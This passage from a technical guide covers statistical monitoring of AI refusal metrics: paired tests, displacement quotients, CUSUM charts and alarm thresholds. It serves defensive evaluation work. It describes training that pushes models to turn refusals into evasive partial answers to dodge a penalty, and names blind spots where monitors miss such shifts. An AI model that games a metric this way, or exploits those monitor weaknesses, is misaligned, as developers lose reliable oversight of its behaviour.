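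The researchers also tested compressed versions of the model. One flipped 8.7% of scores and was as accurate as the original. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, which works out at roughly 1,240 items going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. The flip rates were nearly the same, and only the direction of the flips showed that the second model had got worse. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on flips is a poor test of whether a model has degraded.

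Refusals can be much less stable than these scores. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. With the temperature (the deliberate randomness in a model's output) set to zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label in five runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Two runs would show fewer changes than five, and harmless prompts may behave differently. But some prompts are so close to a boundary between labels that a single label means very little. One request for copyrighted material produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant responses in 20 runs at various temperatures. Two of those runs picked at random would have different labels about 59% of the time.

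Some of this churn comes from the grader. One model had 81 unstable prompts at temperature zero, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of them to grading alone. Grading the same stored outputs twice isolates the grader's contribution because the outputs don't change.

To measure churn directly, the developer should run the old model twice on the full test set and build a transition table from the two runs. Suppose that in the running example, 47 prompts move from full to partial and 44 the other way, 9 from refusal to partial and 10 the other way, and 5 from "other" to partial and 6 the other way. Then 91 prompts move between full and partial answers without any tightening, compared with 95 after it, so there is little reason to suspect real changes in both directions between those two categories. Between refusals and partial answers, 19 prompts move without tightening and 123 after it. About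 61 of the 165 prompts that moved into the partial category after tightening would probably have moved there anyway. The developer should also run the new model twice, since training can make a model more or less consistent.

Churn also widens the margin of error. With N prompts, the variance of a net inflow is approximately

(inflow + outflow) − (inflow − outflow)² ÷ N

For partial answers, the variance is 230 − 5 = 225, so the standard error is 15 prompts and the 95% interval for the net inflow runs from about 71 to 129. If 100 prompts had arrived and none had left, the standard error would have been under 10. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two tests as separate samples would give a standard error of about 19. The gain from pairing is larger when fewer labels change. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for a typical compressed model, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard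 error by a factor of about 2.2.

They also recommend dropping items that never flip, since these take compute to run without adding evidence. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 items had the same result in all ten runs of the original model. This advice could be harmful when monitoring a tightened metric. A penalty on refusals is meant to change how the model responds to prompts that the old model refuses every time, and the filter would remove those prompts.

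Running every prompt several times is a better use of the budget, provided that the analysis doesn't count each run as a separate prompt. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, and five runs of one prompt resemble each other. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* had the same difficulty with patients and relatives who answered several questions each, and it used an adjusted statistic:

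χ² = (Σ dₖ)² ÷ Σ dₖ², where dₖ = (bₖ − cₖ) ÷ nₖ

Here bₖ and cₖ count the moves in each direction for prompt k, and nₖ is its number of paired runs. With one run per prompt, the formula reduces to McNemar's. The same adjustment suits test sets in which many prompts are paraphrases of one original, treating each family of paraphrases as one prompt.

### What live traffic can show

Users rarely send the same prompts before and after a change of model. A developer who monitors live traffic can therefore count the responses in each category before and after the change, which gives the totals of a transition table, but can't fill in the cells that show how many moved from one category to another. Even the totals may come from different questions. If fewer people ask about poisons in December than in November, refusals will fall without any change in the model. The model can also affect the traffic,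 because a user who is refused may rephrase and try again. A model that refuses less often may therefore receive fewer borderline prompts.

Shares from live traffic can show that a category grew by more than chance would explain, but not which category its new cases came from or whether those cases would have had the original failure. A developer who has permission to store prompts can partly answer these questions by replaying a sample of them through both models. This works well for single questions, but in a long conversation the user's later messages depend on the earlier answers, so the replay becomes less realistic with every turn.

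Without pairs, the comparison depends on a control group of cases that the tightening did not affect, which shows what would have happened otherwise. The cleanest control is a random share of users kept on the old model over the same period. A weaker one is a product or topic that the penalty didn't cover. There is a long dispute over whether American hospitals cut readmissions by keeping returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them. Part of that dispute is about how to separate such a shift from existing trends.

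Paired tests may also need a control. If the new model differs from the old one in both its training data and the penalty, the transition table shows their combined effect. A second training run that leaves out only the penalty would separate the two effects.

### The displacement quotient

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. When police concentrate on one neighbourhood, crime there may fall because offenders have moved a few streets away. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to measure this. It uses counts from the target area (A), a neighbouring area (B) and a control area (C), before (0) and after (1) the intervention:

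quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the neighbouring area relative to the control, and the denominator is the same change for the target area. For an AI metric, A is the target category and B is a neighbouring category.

If the intervention worked, the denominator is negative. A rise in the neighbouring area then makes the quotient negative, which indicates displacement, and a fall makes it positive, which indicates that the benefit spread. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) interprets a quotient between 0 and −1 to mean that the neighbouring area lost less than the target area gained, and a quotient below −1 to mean that it lost more. These interpretations fail if the target area did not improve, because rises in both areas also give a positive quotient. The developer should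 therefore confirm that the target category fell before calculating the quotient.

In the running example, refusals fell from 240 to 80 and partial answers rose from 160 to 260. If the control stayed constant, it cancels out of the formula, and the quotient is 100 ÷ −160 = −0.625. For every eight refusals that disappeared, there were five more partial answers.

A change in the control affects the quotient a great deal. Suppose the control is the number of refusals and partial answers among users who stayed on the old model, and it was 400 before the tightening. If it rose to 480, the quotient would be −0.33. If it fell to 320, the quotient would be −1.18, and the same test results would suggest that the penalty had done more harm than good. Bowers and Johnson list this dependence among the method's limitations.

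A negative quotient also means something different for labels than for crimes, because crime can fall in one place without rising elsewhere, while every output needs a label. If the control is constant and the number of outputs is fixed, the quotients of the other categories must add up to −1. Here they are −0.625 for partial answers, −0.25 for full answers and −0.125 for "other". The quotient for full answers is negative even though a rise in full answers is an improvement, so a negative quotient is a warning only for categories that can contain the original failure.

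The quotient measures displacement relative to the improvement. The total net effect combines the two into a single count. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* defines it, in the same notation, as

total net effect = [A₀(C₁/C₀) − A₁] + [B₀(C₁/C₀) − B₁]

With a constant control, this is (240 − 80) + (160 − 260) = 60 fewer refusals and partial answers combined. "Other" gained 20 cases, and full answers gained the remaining 40. The calculation gives partial answers and refusals equal weight as failures. If the developer counts a partial answer as half a failure, the net effect becomes 160 − 50 = 110, so the developer needs to choose the weighting before anyone sees the results.

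### Adding a margin of error

The quotient has no general formula for its margin of error because it divides by numbers that can be close to zero (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018, *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*). If refusals had fallen by 4 and partial answers had risen by 12, both changes could easily be chance, yet the quotient would be −3.

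This is a smaller problem when the target category fell steeply. In the paired test, the fall of 160 refusals has a standard error of about 14, so the divisor is nowhere near zero, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the quotient of about −0.78 to −0.47. For noisier data, Wheeler and Ratcliffe replace the ratios with differences and give the neighbouring area a control of its own:

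displacement difference = (A₁ − A₀) − (Cₐ₁ − Cₐ₀) + (B₁ − B₀) − (C_b₁ − C_b₀)

where Cₐ is the control for the target area and C_b the control for the neighbouring area. A negative result is an overall improvement. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the variance of each count equals its average. The variance of the whole expression is then simply the sum of the eight counts, and the confidence interval follows from it.

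Suppose the running example's totals came from two samples of 2,000 live prompts, and that users who stayed on the old model produced 240 refusals and 160 partial answers in each of two further samples of the same size. The difference is −160 − 0 + 100 − 0 = −60. The eight counts sum to 1,540, so the standard error is 39 and the 95% interval runs from −137 to +17. Because the interval includes zero, the developer couldn't be confident that refusals and partial answers combined had fallen.

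The paired test has far more power. In the transition table, 122 prompts left the combined group of refusals and partial answers and 62 entered it. The net change is again −60, but the standard error is 13.5, which gives an interval of about −86 to −34. Live samples would need to be more than eight times as large to be as precise.

Wheeler and Ratcliffe's method can also test each half separately by setting the other counts to zero. The rise of 100 partial answers then has a standard error of 27, clear evidence of an inflow even in live traffic. The rise of 20 in "other" has a standard error of 13 and could be chance. In the paired test, "other" gained 37 prompts and lost 17, which gives a McNemar's statistic of 7.4, well above the 3.84 needed. A developer therefore needs a fixed test set most for small categories.

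Low statistical power is a familiar problem in studies of policing. With about 5 crimes in each area and period, the standard error is 6.3, so an intervention would have to prevent more than 12 crimes for the effect to be distinguishable from noise, which is more than the target area has. Wheeler notes in a post about the work that with a baseline of 20 crimes, an intervention would have to prevent about 15 to produce even weak evidence of an effect. A null result from a small sample therefore provides very little evidence about whether cases moved, and the developer should work out the smallest change that could be distinguished from noise before treating the result as reassurance.

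The Poisson assumption can overstate or understate how much the counts vary. If each sample has a fixed number of outputs, the counts vary slightly less than the assumption implies, and the standard error in the example would be about 35 instead of 39. But live prompts arrive in clusters, such as when thousands of people ask the same question after a news story, and this can make the counts vary much more.

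The method also assumes that the control would have changed by the same number of cases as the target. This assumption fails when developers keep only a small share of users on the old model, as they often do. If harder questions raised refusals by a quarter, a group that produced 240 refusals would produce 60 more, but a control group a tenth of its size would produce only 6 more. Subtracting the control's change would remove only 6 of those 60 refusals. A ratio works better for proportional changes, and Wheeler describes one in a later post, following a 2021 article by David Wilson. In the post's example, crimes fell from 50 to 30 in the treated area and from 60 to 55 in the control area. Subtracting the control's change gives 15 fewer crimes. The ratio, (30/50) ÷ (55/60) = 0.65, is a fall of 35% relative to the control, and it would be the same if the control area were ten times as large.

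### When neighbouring categories improve

The research on policing largely responded to the worry that focused enforcement only moves crime around. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, reviewed 44 studies and could combine the results of 16. They expressed each effect as an odds ratio, with values above 1 meaning that crime fell relative to the control. Several studies reported more than one result, so they calculated the average twice, once with the most favourable results and once with the least.

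| | Most favourable results | Least favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| Target areas | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Nearby areas | 1.14 | 1.04 |

On average, crime in nearby areas fell slightly, although the lower figure is compatible with no change (95% interval 0.95 to 1.13). Criminologists call such an improvement a diffusion of benefits. In the five randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence about causes, the average for nearby areas was 1.15, with an interval just above 1.

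Of the 44 studies, 39% reported some displacement and 43% reported some diffusion, but about half did not establish whether diffusion occurred, mostly because their authors did not examine it. Where a study had a separate control for the nearby area, using it reduced the estimated benefit there. Bowers and colleagues recommend collecting data for such a control wherever possible.

These averages can't be used to make forecasts for AI metrics. An offender can give up, whereas a model has to produce some output, and training will reinforce any substitute that avoids the penalty. But neighbouring failures can also share a cause, such as a model's tendency to treat alarming words as a sign of bad intent, so a single fix may reduce them together. When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 without its original system prompt, full refusals fell by 24 percentage points and partial refusals fell by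 6. The quotient for partial refusals is −6 ÷ −24 = +0.25. A developer who assumed displacement and looked only for categories that grew would have missed the improvement in partial refusals.

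## Setting alarm thresholds

A developer has to decide how large an inflow must be before anyone acts on it, based on two numbers. The materiality threshold is the smallest inflow that would change the conclusion the developer draws from the metric, and it depends on what the developer wants to claim. The noise limit is the smallest inflow that the test can distinguish from ordinary variation, and it depends on the test's size and design. The developer can therefore determine both before tightening the metric.

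### The materiality threshold

In the running example, the developer would like to claim that refusals fell by 8 points, from 12% to 4%. The claim would need qualifying if much of that fall turned out to be relabelling. If the developer decides that a quarter is too much, the materiality threshold is a quarter of 8 points, which is 2 points or 40 of the 2,000 prompts. In general,

materiality threshold = tolerated share of the gain × size of the gain ÷ weight

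where the weight is how bad a case in the neighbouring category is compared with the original failure. A developer who counts a partial answer as half a refusal would have a threshold of 4 points.

The quarter is a judgement, and another developer might reasonably choose a tenth or a half. A release gate can make the choice less arbitrary. If the gate allows a model to refuse at most 6% of harmless prompts and the model refuses 4%, relabelled refusals amounting to 2 percentage points would use up the margin.

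The threshold should also apply to the combined increase in the categories that can contain the original failure. Three categories that each rose 1.5 points would stay under a 2-point threshold, but together they could undo more than half of the 8-point gain.

### The noise limit

When each period uses a separate sample of prompts, the standard error of a change in a category's share is approximately

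SE = √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the baseline share and n is the number of prompts per period. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this kind of formula for language model evaluations. Partial answers had a baseline share of 8%, so with 2,000 prompts per period the standard error is 0.86 points. A common convention puts the limit at three standard errors, here about 2.6 points.

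The noise limit is therefore above the materiality threshold, so the test is too small for its purpose. A real inflow of 2 points would cross the limit only about a quarter of the time. This is a common problem. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

The same formula gives the sample size that the developer needs. A test has 80% power if it would detect a real inflow of the chosen size four times in five. Measured changes scatter around the true one, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its average. For 80% of the measurements to exceed three standard errors, the true inflow must therefore be 3.84 standard errors. Setting d = 3.84 × SE, where d is the inflow to detect, and solving for n gives

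n = 3.84² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With p = 0.08 and d = 0.02, the required sample is about 5,400 prompts per period. It rises to about 5,600 after accounting for the slightly larger variance once partial answers reach 10%. Detecting an inflow half as large requires four times as many prompts.

Running both models on the same prompts takes fewer prompts than using separate samples. The noise then comes from prompts that change category between runs, which the developer can count in a transition table for two runs of the old model. In the running example, 61 prompts moved into the partial category between those runs and 60 moved out. Allowing slightly more, 65 each way, the standard error is √130, or 11.4 prompts. An alarm set at three standard errors would trigger at 34 prompts, or 1.7 points, which is below the materiality threshold. It would still miss a true inflow of exactly 2 points about one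 time in three, and detecting such an inflow 80% of the time would take roughly 2,500 prompts.

Running each model several times and averaging the results lowers the limit further. With four runs of each, the churn variance falls to a quarter and the limit to about 0.9 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. On a benchmark of 164 questions, averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get the same effect, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

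### When the standard error is too small

Like McNemar's test, these formulas assume independent prompts, and a test set with several questions about one passage breaks that assumption. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Allowing for the grouping raised them from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a maths test that repeats each problem in several languages, they rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

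When prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 2,000 prompts in the running example were 400 requests with five paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be √3, and the limit for separate samples would be 4.5 points instead of 2.6.

In live traffic, the share of partial answers also varies with the mix of questions. With 200,000 outputs a week, the standard error of one week's share is only 0.06 points, so a three-standard-error limit would be 0.18 points above the baseline. Changes in the mix can easily move the share by more than that from one week to the next. Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes*, warn that in such cases most data points fall outside limits based on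 sampling error alone.

The statistician David Laney developed a method that accounts for variation between periods as well as sampling variation. The AI developer expresses each baseline week's share as a number of standard errors from the average. If sampling were the only source of variation, these scores would have a standard deviation of about 1. If the standard deviation is actually 5, the developer multiplies the limits by 5, which gives 0.9 points in this example.

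Smaller groups need wider limits. A topic with 200 prompts per period has a noise limit of about 8 points for partial answers, so applying the overall limit of 2.6 points to every topic would produce many false alarms. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* makes a similar point about hospitals, which treat very different numbers of patients in the same period.

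### Warnings and alarms

Two levels are more useful than a single limit, with which the developer must treat a suspicious result as either nothing or an emergency. An inflow above two standard errors produces a warning, and someone reads a sample of the outputs. An inflow above both three standard errors and the materiality threshold produces an alarm, and the developer withholds the claim or the release until someone has explained the inflow.

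When the paired results arrive, the developer divides the net inflow by √(inflow + outflow) to get the square root of McNemar's statistic. This calculation uses the moves that occurred, whereas the earlier figure of 34 prompts was for planning.

| Category | In | Out | Net inflow | Standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 165 | 65 | 100 (5 points) | 6.6 | Alarm |
| Other | 37 | 17 | 20 (1 point) | 2.7 | Warning |

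Had the two periods used separate prompts, the figures would have been 5.8 and 2.3 standard errors, with the same results.

The 95% interval for "other" runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. Its upper end is below the materiality threshold, so the developer can say with reasonable confidence that "other" alone did not undo a quarter of the gain. The lack of an alarm would not justify that claim, because a small test produces few alarms even when there is a real change. Together, the two categories gained 120 cases, equal to three quarters of the fall in refusals.

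Some categories need no statistical limit. If the team removes prompts from the test, it knows exactly how many it removed, so the noise limit is zero and every removal needs a reason. Success categories are large, so their noise limits are wide enough to hide real changes. Full answers have a baseline of 78%, which gives a noise limit of 3.9 points in separate samples. If the grader wrongly passed enough failures to add 2 points, the increase would usually stay within that limit, and only a check of the passed outputs would find it.

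### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the developer monitors six categories every week: the four neighbours of a refusal, full answers and "other". That makes 312 checks a year. If nothing changes, the measured rate will still appear to rise by more than three standard errors in 0.135% of checks and by more than two in 2.3%. The developer should therefore expect about 0.4 false alarms a year with a threshold of three standard errors and about 7 with a threshold of two. The materiality threshold will screen out some of the false alarms at three standard errors.

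The calculation depends heavily on an accurate standard error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error is underestimated by that much, a nominal limit of three standard errors is actually between 1.2 and 1.8, and expected false alarms rise from 0.4 a year to between 11 and 36.

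The three-standard-deviation rule is also unreliable for rare categories. If a test averages two blank outputs per run, the threshold is 6.2, but seven or more blanks would occur by chance in 0.45% of runs, over three times the nominal rate. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, mention a common rule of thumb that the expected count should be at least five, and suggest exact binomial limits as an alternative.

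False alarms may also cluster, because every weekly comparison uses the same baseline. If the baseline run happened to contain unusually few partial answers, every later week will look too high. Using several baseline runs reduces this risk.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for many checks, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that chance below 5% over a year, each of the 312 checks can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.016%, which corresponds to a limit of 3.6 standard errors. The paired noise limit would then rise from 1.7 to just over 2 points, slightly above the materiality threshold again. A developer who can investigate one false alarm every two or three years would do better to keep the limit at three standard errors.

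### Looking repeatedly at growing data

Checking a fresh sample each week is different from repeatedly testing one growing sample, as developers often do when a new model's live results accumulate. If nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. Each further test of the growing sample raises the overall chance, and someone who keeps testing until the result is significant will eventually get a false alarm.

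Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a test that remains valid however often the developer looks. For one category with s cases among n outputs and a baseline share of θ, a simple version calculates

O = B(s + 1, n − s + 1) ÷ [θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

where B is the beta function. The denominator is the probability of the observed sequence if the share is still θ. The numerator is the average probability of that sequence over all possible shares. O therefore measures how much better "some other share" explains the data than the baseline does. The full test does the same for all the categories at once.

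The developer raises an alarm when O reaches 1/u, where u is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. If that chance is 5%, the threshold is 20. O starts at 1, and if the baseline is correct, its expected value after the next output equals its current value. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, just as a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins.

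If 56 of the first 430 outputs are partial answers (13%) and the baseline is 8%, O is about 22, just past the limit. In a single conventional test, the same result would be 3.8 standard errors above the baseline. The anytime-valid test requires stronger evidence because it can be checked after every output. In Lindon and Malek's simulation of 10,000 streams in which nothing had changed, repeated chi-squared tests rejected the correct baseline 654 times. The anytime-valid test did so 37 times, far fewer than the 500 that a 5% rate allows, so it can be slow to react.

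If the developer applied the test to all the categories in the running example, it would soon reject the baseline because refusals fell, which was the purpose of the penalty. To monitor inflows, the developer should instead test each watched category against all the others combined, and divide u by the number of categories.

The test also treats the baseline as exactly known. Lindon and Malek avoid this with a version that compares two groups over the same period. If 10% of traffic stays on the old model and the penalty made no difference, about 10% of partial answers should come from the old model, even if the overall rate changes from day to day. This version needs only the counts of partial answers. A streaming company used it to compare new software with the existing version and took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices.

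### Slow inflows

Training can also move cases a little at a time, over many checkpoints or releases. A fixed limit uses only the latest period, so a small inflow may persist for months without crossing it. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence from successive periods instead. For period t, let zₜ be the category's excess over its baseline share, in standard errors. The chart starts at zero and calculates

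Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the developer raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the developer wants to detect, stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The maximum prevents a long run of low values from offsetting a later rise. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose the weekly excesses are 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.8, 1.9, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.6. No week reaches even the warning level of two standard errors, but the sum rises from 0.7 in the first week to 4.2 in the seventh, then crosses the limit in the eighth, at 5.3.

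The usual way to compare such rules is by average run length, the average number of periods before an alarm. For a sustained rise of one standard error, a fixed limit of three requires a further fluctuation of two standard errors. That happens 2.275% of the time, so the average delay is 1 ÷ 0.02275, or 44 periods. For the cumulative sum, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses quantities from a standard approximation,

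average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

where Δ is the shift minus k and b is h + 1.166. With a shift of 1, this gives 10.3 periods. The exact value in the tables that SAS publishes for its statistics software is 10.38. With weekly checks, the difference is between about ten weeks and ten months.

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares the two methods over a range of shifts, using limits in both directions.

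| Sustained shift, in standard errors | Fixed limit of three | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than the fixed limit and has fewer false alarms. When monitoring only for rises, the average time to a false alarm is 931 periods with the cumulative sum and 741 with the fixed limit. The fixed limit detects shifts above about 2.5 standard errors faster, so a developer can sensibly use both.

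This advantage depends on an accurate baseline. If the baseline is half a standard error too low, every ordinary week appears to show a rise of that size, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 931 periods to 38, according to the SAS tables. A single baseline run as large as each weekly sample would often be that far off. Sixteen such runs would cut the typical error to a quarter of a standard error, but even that error would reduce the average to 142 periods.

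The average run length can also mislead, because individual run lengths vary so much. Neuburger and colleagues point out that more than half of false alarms occur before the average run length.

One study compared four types of chart on yes-or-no hospital outcomes, with similar false-alarm rates. When the outcome rate rose from 10% to 15%, the cumulative sum detected the change after an average of 330 patients, against 400 for a fixed limit with some additional rules. When the rate rose from 10% to 20%, the averages were 70 and 200. Part of the reason is that the cumulative sum in this study is updated after every patient, while the fixed limit is checked only at the end of a reporting period.

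A developer can do the same with individual outputs. If partial answers make up 8% of outputs at baseline and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, each partial answer adds 0.62 to the sum and any other output subtracts 0.08. The sum tends to grow once partial answers exceed about 11% of outputs.

The developer knows when the tightening took effect, so the chart can begin at that point with a value above zero, called a head start. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, a head start speeds up the response to a shift present from the beginning and has little effect on the run length when there is no shift.

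### Calibrating alarms on ordinary periods

A developer with enough history can avoid most of these assumptions by comparing each new period with past periods in which nothing was wrong. Ahmed (2026), in *RankShift*, tested such a method on computer logs. It measures how far the category shares in each time window are from a set of reference shares. For a category with reference share q and current share p, the contribution is

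c = (p − q)² ÷ q

and the window's score is the sum of the contributions. The method also records whether each category gained or lost share. Categories missing from the reference data receive a very small share, since dividing by zero would be impossible.

In the running example, the contributions are 0.053 for refusals, 0.031 for partial answers, 0.005 for "other" and 0.0005 for full answers. The largest comes from the intended fall in refusals, so the total score would be high after any successful tightening. RankShift's ranking of the categories that gained share is more useful here and puts partial answers first. "Other" ranks above full answers even though it gained half as many cases, because it was much rarer to begin with.

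To set the alert level, Ahmed scores a separate collection of n normal windows and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of normal windows that scored at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

An alert occurs when the p-value is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution shape, but new normal windows must resemble the old ones. It also needs a lot of history, because the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of past normal windows. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least 19 normal windows, and a 1% rate requires at least 99, which would take almost two years to collect with weekly windows.

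Ahmed tested the alerts on a file system's logs (HDFS) and on the logs of two supercomputers (BGL and Thunderbird).

| Requested false-alarm rate | HDFS: false alarms / detected | BGL: false alarms / detected | Thunderbird: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% / 100% | 0.6% / 49.0% | 0.8% / 2.4% |
| 5% | 4.1% / 100% | 3.8% / 76.0% | 4.6% / 21.3% |
| 10% | 9.8% / 100% | 8.0% / 76.7% | 9.4% / 52.7% |

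The false-alarm rates never exceeded the requested rates, while detection ranged from perfect to very poor. Calibrating on normal periods controls false alarms but does not show how many real changes the method will miss.

Ahmed also reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On HDFS, RankShift reached 0.999, compared with 1.000 for a neural network trained on the same counts. RankShift reached 0.983 on Thunderbird, compared with 0.949 for the network, and 0.699 on BGL, compared with 0.864.

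The AUROC of 0.983 for Thunderbird looks inconsistent with detecting 21.3% of abnormal windows. Part of the explanation, which Ahmed gives, is that a method can rank windows well overall and still miss many at a strict threshold. This can't account for the whole difference, because the detection rates in the table would limit the AUROC on the same windows to about 0.94. The two tests used different reference periods, which probably explains the rest. A developer should therefore measure the detection rate with the threshold and baseline that the alarm will use.

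In the experiment most relevant to relabelling, Ahmed took 400 normal BGL windows and moved an average of 18.5% of their events out of the largest categories, keeping the total number of events fixed. When the events went to categories that were rare in the reference data, RankShift's AUROC was 0.787. When they all went to common categories, RankShift's AUROC fell to 0.398, while the neural network's was 0.594.

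An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered windows tended to look more normal than the originals. This is partly because the score divides each category's contribution by its reference share. Spreading events from a window's largest categories over generally common ones may also have brought its mix closer to the average. For AI metrics, the equivalent is a failure that moves into the success category. A 1-point inflow into "other" adds 39 times as much to the score as the same inflow into full answers.

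Changes within a residual category can also cancel out before the method calculates a score, since RankShift treats everything in "other" as one group.

### Testing the alarm

The developer can test a threshold before relying on it. Kaplan compared two samples of the same model, which should show no difference, and then measured models fine-tuned on medical advice containing known, varying proportions of harmful content. The method also requires deciding in advance how small a change must be to count as "no change" and reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

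The developer tests an inflow alarm in two ways. The first test applies the full rule to two runs of the old model, which should rarely trigger an alarm. In the second, the developer replaces 40 of the stored refusals with human-written evasive or partial answers, then runs the grader and the alarm as usual. If the alarm misses this 2-point inflow in most trials, it is not sensitive enough for the materiality threshold.

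Kaplan's results also show that an overall score or a model's settings can hide a change in behaviour. In a preliminary test of seven types of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though two types shifted clearly. In the main experiment, a reasoning model trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With its reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful proportion grew. The developer should therefore test the alarm with the settings users will have, and repeat the test if those settings change.

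A threshold that works for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A cumulative-sum rule detected drift in only 6 of 18 conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simpler threshold on another measure detected drift in 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations with no drift. The samples are small, but the failures are large enough to suggest remeasuring churn and the noise limit for each new model.

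### Choosing levels by cost

Three standard errors is a conventional threshold, but the right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation and perhaps a delayed release. A missed inflow leaves users with failures that the developer believes it has fixed. Neuburger and colleagues accept more false alarms for a hospital team's internal monitoring than for published death rates, where a false alarm can do more damage.

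A rough calculation is often enough to set the limit. With six categories and weekly checks, lowering it from three standard errors to two adds about 6.7 false alarms a year. It also cuts the average delay in detecting a sustained inflow of two standard errors from 6.3 weeks to 2. If one such inflow occurs each year, the lower limit is worthwhile when detecting it 4.3 weeks sooner justifies more than 6.7 extra investigations, or about 1.6 per week.

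The two-level scheme makes this choice easier because one response is less disruptive than the other. Reading 50 outputs after a warning takes little effort, so seven false warnings a year are tolerable. Delaying a release disrupts more work, which justifies the stricter limit. A neighbouring category that may contain dangerous failures can have a lower limit than the others.

### Resetting the baseline

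A baseline becomes less useful as it ages. On BGL, RankShift's AUROC was 0.923 when Ahmed chose the reference and test windows at random from the whole log, but 0.699 when the reference came from the first half of the log and the test from the second. Ahmed recommends refreshing the reference shares and calibration scores after a sustained harmless change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly argues that operators may need to suspend the old statistical guarantees and rebuild them after a confirmed change in a system's behaviour.

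Resetting the baseline too readily can hide the inflow the developer is looking for. If partial answers rise by half a point with each release and the developer compares each release only with the previous one, no comparison will reach the paired noise limit of 1.7 points. After eight releases, partial answers will have risen by 4 points, half the original gain from the fall in refusals. The developer should permanently keep the baseline from before the tightening and compare every release with it, using a newer baseline only to detect sudden changes.

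Resetting the baseline is justified when someone has identified the cause of a change and decided that the change is acceptable, for example because a new safety policy calls for partial answers to certain prompts. A recurring alarm is not a reason to reset the baseline. Restarting a cumulative sum at zero after an alarm is different because it clears the accumulated evidence but leaves the baseline unchanged.

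### Writing the thresholds down

The developer should record all these choices before the tightening, because afterwards they could easily find a defensible threshold that gives the result they prefer. The 5-point rise in partial answers exceeds a materiality threshold of a quarter or a half of the gain, but not one of two thirds (5.3 points). Counting a partial answer as a third of a refusal would raise the original threshold from 2 points to 6 and also remove the alarm. The rise in "other" triggers a warning at 2.7 standard errors, but would not trigger one if the developer raised the warning level to three.

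The record should state the tolerated share of the gain, the weight of each category, the formula for the standard error, the number and timing of the checks, and both levels. It should also name the person who responds to an alarm and the conditions for resetting the baseline. Since the size of the gain isn't known yet, the developer can write the materiality threshold as a fraction of whatever gain the test shows.

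## Refusals that turn into partial answers

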